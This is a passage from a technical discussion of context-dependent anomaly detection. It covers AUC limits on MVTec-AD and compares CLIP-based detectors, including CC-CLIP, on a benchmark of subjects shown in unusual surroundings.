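The high scores in product inspection come from collections in which almost no defective item looks like a normal example of another product. A cracked bottle, for instance, doesn't look like a sound screw. The earlier limit on the average AUC is 1 − q/2, where q is the share of novelties that look like another product's normal images. Dinomaly2 has an AUC of 0.999 on MVTec-AD, so if these novelties are spread evenly over the other products, q can be at most 0.2%, or two or three of the 1,258 defective images.

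Suppose an undamaged screw turns up on the bottle line. A detector trained only on bottles should give it a high score. Dinomaly2 has learned that such screws are normal, and its class token will identify the image as a screw, so it has no basis for a high score. If 10% of the novelties were mix-ups of this kind, the average AUC could be at most 0.95, however good the network.

Taking the minimum over machines has the same weakness because it picks the most compatible context, as Wilkinghoff and colleagues argue in their position paper. The small losses in the sound experiment are consistent with this argument, because a broken fan rarely sounds like a healthy pump. In Rushe and Mac Namee's test with handwritten digits, every novel digit was normal in another context, and the pooled network performed close to chance.

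Tests in which the novelty is a different kind of object don't provide the missing evidence either, because what counts as novel never depends on context. In a common version, five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes count as normal and the other five as novel throughout the test.

Mishra, Stricker and Rambach (2026), in *Conditional Compatibility Learning for Context-Dependent Anomaly Detection*, built a test in which what counts as normal depends on the surroundings. For example, a runner is normal on a track and an anomaly on a highway. The test set has 1,026 photographs of 15 kinds of subject, 479 of them in the wrong surroundings. For training, they generated 23,000 artificial images, both normal and anomalous. The table compares the AUCs of CLIP-based detectors on this test and on MVTec-AD, for which the detectors had trained on another collection of products.

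| Detector | MVTec-AD | Subjects in context |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without adaptation | 0.861 | 0.412 |
| WinCLIP | 0.918 | 0.552 |
| AnomalyCLIP | 0.909 | 0.601 |
| AdaCLIP | 0.900 | 0.543 |
| AA-CLIP | 0.920 | 0.615 |
| CC-CLIP | 0.942 | 0.802 |

The five older detectors are good at finding defects but close to chance, or below it, at judging whether a subject fits its surroundings. The photographs show the surroundings, so the information is in x. Mishra and colleagues attribute the failure to the features. They prove that if a network gives the same features to a subject in two scenes, and the subject is normal in only one of them, no detector that uses those features can be right about both, because it must give both the same verdict. A penalty that makes features independent of the background would create this situation.

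The proof requires identical features, and CLIP's are only similar. Results from CC-CLIP, the researchers' own detector, suggest that this similarity matters. CC-CLIP adds small trainable parts to the early layers of the same frozen network to produce separate descriptions of the subject, the surroundings and the whole scene. The AUC was 0.632 with the subject description alone, 0.589 with the surroundings alone, 0.605 with the whole scene alone and 0.802 with all three. The frozen network's early layers therefore contain useful information about the surroundings that the usual summary of the image loses.

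CC-CLIP was trained on images of subjects in the wrong places, so it is not strictly a novelty detector. When Mishra and colleagues trained CC-CLIP and WinCLIP on only normal images, their AUCs fell to 0.704 and 0.508. General vision-language models can also judge such photographs without special training. The better of two small ones, Qwen2-VL with about two billion parameters, had an AUC of 0.731 when asked to rate how normal the scene was, and 0.695 when asked how typical it was. Larger models may well do better.

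All these detectors learn general patterns of which subjects usually appear in which places. CC-CLIP flagged a tent on the roof of an off-road vehicle, although such tents are common. Mishra and colleagues warn that ideas about what belongs where differ between cultures and regions, so a detector may raise false alarms in places that its training images don't represent. They advise users to test the detector on data from their own setting first.
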